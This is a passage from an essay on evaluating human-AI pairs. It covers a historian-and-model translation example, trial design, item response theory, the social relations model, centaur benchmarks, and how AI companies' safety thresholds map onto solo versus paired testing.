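Suppose a publisher wants to know whether the historian and her model can translate parish accounts to his 80% standard. He can't learn much from published experiments, because most of them test people in a single session with a model they haven't worked with before. He has to define what this particular pair consists of and then test it.

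Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a result about an AI agent is really about a configured system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model, such as its prompts, memory, tools and permission checks. E is the environment the system acts in, and U is the user or institution that gives the system a goal and the authority to pursue it. Zhu and Cai point to coding agents, whose results can change noticeably when developers redesign the commands available to the model without changing the model.

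U isn't always the person in the pair, though. Zhu and Cai distinguish whoever delegates the work from an operator, who approves steps or takes over and who, they say, acts through the harness. When the historian works for herself, she is both. When the publisher hires her, he is U and she is only an operator, so someone could fill in all four letters without recording who worked with the model. A result about a pair needs a fifth entry for that person.

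| Part | In the historian's case | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version the provider currently offers | An overnight replacement |
| Harness | A chat window, photo upload and two years of saved notes | Switching the notes off |
| Environment | The village's parish accounts and a Frisian dictionary | Letters instead of accounts |
| Delegator | A publisher who wants 80% of entries right | A museum that only needs a summary |
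| Person | The historian, who knows the village and this model's habits | A student who knows neither |

Standard evaluations have no entry for the pair. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* defines the subject of an evaluation as whatever the capability claim is about, usually an AI system. It sets aside most studies with human participants as "impact evaluations", which treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect. That is a sensible way to study how a model affects the historian, but it does not cover the claim that she and the model can do something together.

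### Running the trial

Whom to recruit depends on the claim being tested. To evaluate one pair, the publisher needs only one historian but many tasks. A company that wants to know what its customers can do with a model needs a sample of customers, including some who are bad at using it. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) identifies people's skill at working with AI as an especially important confounding variable and suggests that learning to measure it would be a good place to start.

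The historian can't translate the same entry twice as if it were new, so the publisher needs matched sets of entries. He could shuffle 200 entries and have her translate 100 alone and 100 with the model. With several participants, he would also vary which set comes first, since people tire and pick up Frisian as they go. The model can translate all 200 alone, provided its saved notes don't contain the answers from an earlier round.

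The person and the model should also each be tested alone with the resources they have in the pair. The historian keeps her dictionary and gets as much time per entry as she has with the model. The model gets as many attempts and as much computation as it uses in the pair. Matching computation matters because the model in CentaurEval processed more than four times as much text with a person as without one.

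Using a hundred entries per condition is reasonable because chance affects the observed success rate more in a smaller sample. A pair whose true success rate is 80% will get 18 or more right out of 20 about one time in five, so a score of 18 is weak evidence that the pair does better than 80%. The same pair would get 90 or more right out of 100 less than 1% of the time.

Testing the same pairs repeatedly also shows whether some are much more reliable than average, as may have been true in CentaurEval. Suppose many pairs each attempt four tasks and succeed on 80% of them overall. If every pair has an 80% chance on every task, about 41% of pairs (0.8⁴) will succeed on all four. If instead four pairs in five always succeed and the rest never do, 80% will succeed on all four. Only in the second case can a publisher find a pair that always succeeds. Zhu and Cai describe a similar problem with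 agents alone. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it every time.

After that, the publisher can change one member of the pair, and finally take the model away. Each comparison supports a different claim.

| Comparison | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the 80% standard, on many tasks | The pair reliably meets it | The pair can do the task |
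| Pair against the person alone | The pair does better | The model helps this person |
| Pair, person and model, each against the standard | Only the pair meets it | Both members are needed |
| Same model with other people | They all meet it | The model can do it with any reasonable user |
| Same person with other models | She meets it with each | She can do it with any good model |
| Person alone, before and after | She does better afterwards | She has learned part of the task |

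These claims can come apart. The model may help the historian enormously, for example, while the pair still falls short of the standard.

### Two abilities instead of one

The psychometric method known as *item response theory* offers a way to separate how good someone is from how hard her questions were. Riedl and Weidmann use it to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, built a Bayesian model that also allows for changes in how people behave from moment to moment. A much simpler version shows the idea. Let *b* be the difficulty of a question, θ (theta) a person's ability alone and κ (kappa) her ability with the AI. Then:

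P(right alone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P(right with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − b))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Suppose Ann has an ability of θ = 0 alone and κ = 1.5 with the AI, while Ben has θ = 1 and κ = 1.2. On a question of difficulty 0, Ann has a 50% chance alone and an 82% chance with the AI. Ben has a 73% chance alone and 77% with it. An employer who hired on a solo test would therefore choose Ben, even though Ann would do better in a job done with AI.

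Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The data seem to come from ChatBench, so this is a new analysis but probably not independent evidence. A statistical model with two separate abilities predicted answers better than one that treated them as the same. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports an improvement in predictive score of 50.9, about five times its standard error.

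Riedl and Weidmann report on their project page that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. In the terms used here, these gains are augmentation because they come from comparing people with AI to people without it, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. People who were weaker alone gained the most, but the stronger ones still scored highest with AI.

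Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with a better *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better with the AI but no better alone. That makes sense if working with a model partly means guessing what information the model lacks, as the historian does with the names of fields. For people at the bottom of the scale, the estimated benefit of the AI was about zero, but the uncertainty range is wide enough to include a real benefit or real harm.

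People did better with the AI even on questions it could not solve alone, and those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions it could solve. This is hard to explain if users were only copying answers. Some of the gain might come from having a second try at a multiple-choice question. A control group given a second try without the AI would test this.

### Swapping partners

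We can't tell from separate estimates of θ and κ whether a person works well with this model in particular. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* points out that an experiment with a single AI partner can't identify effects specific to the pairing. To identify them, we need to test each of several people with each of several models.

Psychologists who study pairs of people have a standard way to analyse such data, which David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie call the social relations model. Adapted to people and AI models, it says roughly that:

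score = overall average + person effect + model effect + pair effect + noise

Suppose the historian and the student each translate parish accounts with two models.

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Student | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Average | 67.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

The historian is 10 points above the overall average of 62.5%, and Model A is 5 points above it. If only these two effects mattered, she would score 62.5 + 10 + 5 = 77.5% with Model A. She scores 85%, so the pair effect is 7.5 points, perhaps because she has spent two years learning where Model A goes wrong. To check whether the 7.5 points are noise, the publisher would have to test the same combinations again.

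The pair effect is the best evidence this kind of trial can give that the particular pairing matters, but a joint capability doesn't require one. If the effect were zero and she scored 77.5% with Model A, a publisher who wanted 75% would still need both her and Model A, since she would score only 67.5% with Model B.

The person and model effects are useful too. In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo (2025) argues that when people mostly work in hybrids and collectives with AI, we should judge an individual, human or machine, by what they contribute to the teams they will join. On the numbers above, the historian contributes 20 points more than the student. That figure depends on the choice of models and would shrink if both people switched to a model that scored 95% with anyone.

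Evaluating pairs could also change how models rank. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Gagan Bansal and others that maximizing an AI's accuracy on its own can make a human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when such a system will fail. A company that chose between models on their solo scores might therefore pick the one that works less well with its staff.

### Exams with the internet switched on

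Schools already have to decide whether to test students with or without their tools. Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, distinguish three kinds of assessment. In the first, the tool is a temporary support that the student should eventually do without. In the second, the tool counts as part of what the student knows, so it belongs in the exam. In the third, the examiner takes away a tool that has become part of the student's thinking, which Heersmink and Knight compare to knocking down a bridge to see how people try to cross.

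They argue that schools focus too much on testing what students can do unaided, and describe an exception in Denmark. After a pilot study, Danish high schools let students use the internet in exams on subjects including mathematics and Danish, but barred websites where they could communicate with one another. The students could look up formulas and check their calculations, but they still had to know which formula to look for and whether to believe what they found.

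A language model makes such an exam harder to design because it might answer the whole paper while the candidate copies, as the historian's nephew does with his tax letters. An examiner who wants to assess students working with a model therefore has to know how well the model does alone. Otherwise, the grades may mostly measure the model.

Testing the student alone before and after several months with the model shows whether she learned from it or lost a skill. The publisher has a more practical reason to test without the model, which is to find out what would happen to his edition if the provider went out of business.

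### Benchmarks for centaurs

Several researchers want tests of people with AI to become a normal part of AI evaluation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that such an evaluation must specify who the human is, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the outcome is scored. It can draw participants from a pool or let competitors bring their own. The second option is better for testing claims about a practised pair, because someone drawn from a pool may never have worked with the model.

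The Lab borrows a formula from economics. If K is the model's budget of text or computation and L is the person's time in minutes, then model *i* has a production function:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the performance of the person and model together, fᵢ(0, L) is the person alone, and fᵢ(K, 0) is the model alone. In the parish accounts, an hour of the historian's time might raise the score from 55% to 85%. The better model gets 90% alone, and the same hour raises that only to 92%. The formula shows how much each extra minute of a person's time adds, and when it is no longer worth paying for. The Lab's own evaluations are still in preparation.

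Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software, using problems that people have reported in public code. Participants would work in one of four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, or the two taking turns at a distance. Researchers would record how many problems were solved, how long it took, and whether people accepted the right suggestions and overruled the wrong ones. They would also test people without AI before and afterwards. Comparing the two joint conditions would be particularly useful because it could show whether close interaction improves on delegation. But researchers would need to repeat the trials and change partners to learn much about any one pair.

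Both groups also want to evaluate pairs because they think developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so tests of AI against people encourage AI that replaces people. That may be right, but it is an argument about incentives. It doesn't show that a pair ever holds a capability, and even someone who rejects it might want to know what a pair can do.

*Joint activity testing* comes from cognitive systems engineering, the field that introduced the concept of joint cognitive systems. Its distinctive feature is that the tester chooses some cases in which the machine does well, some in which it does badly, and some in between. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods used this approach in a 2025 study of AI that predicts medical emergencies. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess 10 historical patient cases with different combinations of AI predictions and explanations.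 The participants did better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and worse when they were most misleading.

An average over ordinary cases could easily hide that second result, because a good system is seldom badly wrong. If it is wrong about one patient in a hundred and the nurses always follow it, the pair's average will look excellent, but that patient will be worse off than without the system. For the same reason, a test of the historian and her model would include many entries with misleading field names, where she is most likely to miss a fluent mistranslation.

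Tests of human-model pairs are still rare in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on systems that met its definition of agentic AI, and only two of those reports evaluated nurses and AI working together in live conditions.

### Dangerous models and dangerous people

In their safety frameworks, AI companies specify how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. How to test for these thresholds depends on whether the capability belongs to the model alone or to a person and a model together.

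In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The capability here belongs to a state program with access to the model. In the same update, Anthropic set another threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, which the model would do by itself.

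The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined its risk levels for biological and chemical threats both by what a model helps people do and by what it can do alone. Roughly, a model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached "Critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process with suitable equipment and no human intervention.

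| Wording | Implied bearer | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a novice to make a known threat | A novice with the model | Novices with and without it |
| Helps an expert to make a new threat | An expert with the model | Experts with and without it |
| Uplifts a state weapons program | An organisation with the model | Hard to test directly |
| Automates entry-level research | The model and its software | The model alone |

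The biology study with novices is the kind of evidence needed for the first row. We couldn't learn much from it about experts, who might benefit more from the same model or might have little left to gain.

A more recent threshold in Anthropic's policy fits neither pattern. It applies to AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one, and in April 2026 the company clarified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Productivity would describe researchers working with models, whereas the rate of progress describes a whole company or field and might double with people doing half the work or none of it. No trial of one model or one pair could measure that rate directly.

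These wordings keep changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. But any threshold that mentions help has to specify who is being helped and what their performance is compared with.

### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

Testing pairs costs far more than testing models alone, which could finish the same tasks overnight. If 30 people each did 20 tasks alone and 20 with each of two models, at half an hour per task, the 1,800 tasks would take 900 hours of paid work, plus the time to mark the answers.

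Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers of testing. Developers would test models alone for quick screening, use AI models trained to simulate users as cheap substitutes while refining a design, and recruit real participants when a system is close to release. There is some evidence that simulated users can work. Chang and colleagues found that training one on part of the ChatBench data raised the correlation between its predicted scores and the real ones by more than 20 points on new questions.

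Strictly speaking, a test with a simulated user measures two models working together. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably show too little of real people's biases, tiredness and variety, and recommend them only for early screening. A simulated historian would also have to know about the Red Sisters, and someone would have to get that knowledge from the real historian.

A more serious problem is that a careful study may take a year, by which time few people will use the model it tested. One response is to keep a panel of people and retest them whenever a new model comes out. If someone's ability to work with AI carries over from one model to the next, researchers would need only a few new trials to assess each new model. Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that such a general ability exists, but they cover only two models, so they can't show how long an estimate of it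 stays valid.

Results may also hold for only one population. The Oxford trial tested members of the public, and doctors using the same models might have described the cases better. This is a reason to name the population in the claim, as in "adults without medical training can't reliably identify these conditions with GPT-4o". A model's solo score also depends on who writes the prompt, so leaving people out of the test doesn't avoid the problem. In the Oxford trial's solo test, a researcher gave the model a complete and well-written description, which patients seldom do.

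Finally, the model may come to do a task at least as well without a person. This is already true of many tasks, and a trial of pairs can detect it. If the historian's extra hour adds nothing to the model's score, or lowers it, the publisher learns that he can do without her on the accounts. He would not learn this by testing only the pair, so a good trial always includes the model alone.

### When to test the model alone

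Some systems will work without a user. If an agent is going to translate 300 letters overnight, the publisher should test it without a historian's help. Kulveit and colleagues say the same about self-driving cars, which need thorough testing by themselves even though they share the road with human drivers and have people monitoring them.

Solo tests are also a good first check for danger. If a model can carry out a dangerous task alone, a user will often only need to ask it to, so there is little point in waiting for a study of pairs. But a model that fails alone may still succeed with an expert who supplies the missing step, so a low solo score is much weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Kulveit and colleagues say that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks of misuse. In the biology study, however, the models alone often did better than the novices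 using them, so that claim is too strong as a general rule.

For benefits, by contrast, the risk is reading too much into a high solo score. The Oxford trial found that such a score doesn't show that patients will get good advice. A low solo score may be a reason to skip an expensive study, unless there is reason to think people can supply what the model lacks.

Testing the model alone is also better when the person's contribution doesn't vary, as with the Dutch tax letters. A trial with the historian's nephew and 30 people like him would take hundreds of hours and mostly measure how carefully they copy, whereas a tax adviser could mark the model's replies in an afternoon.
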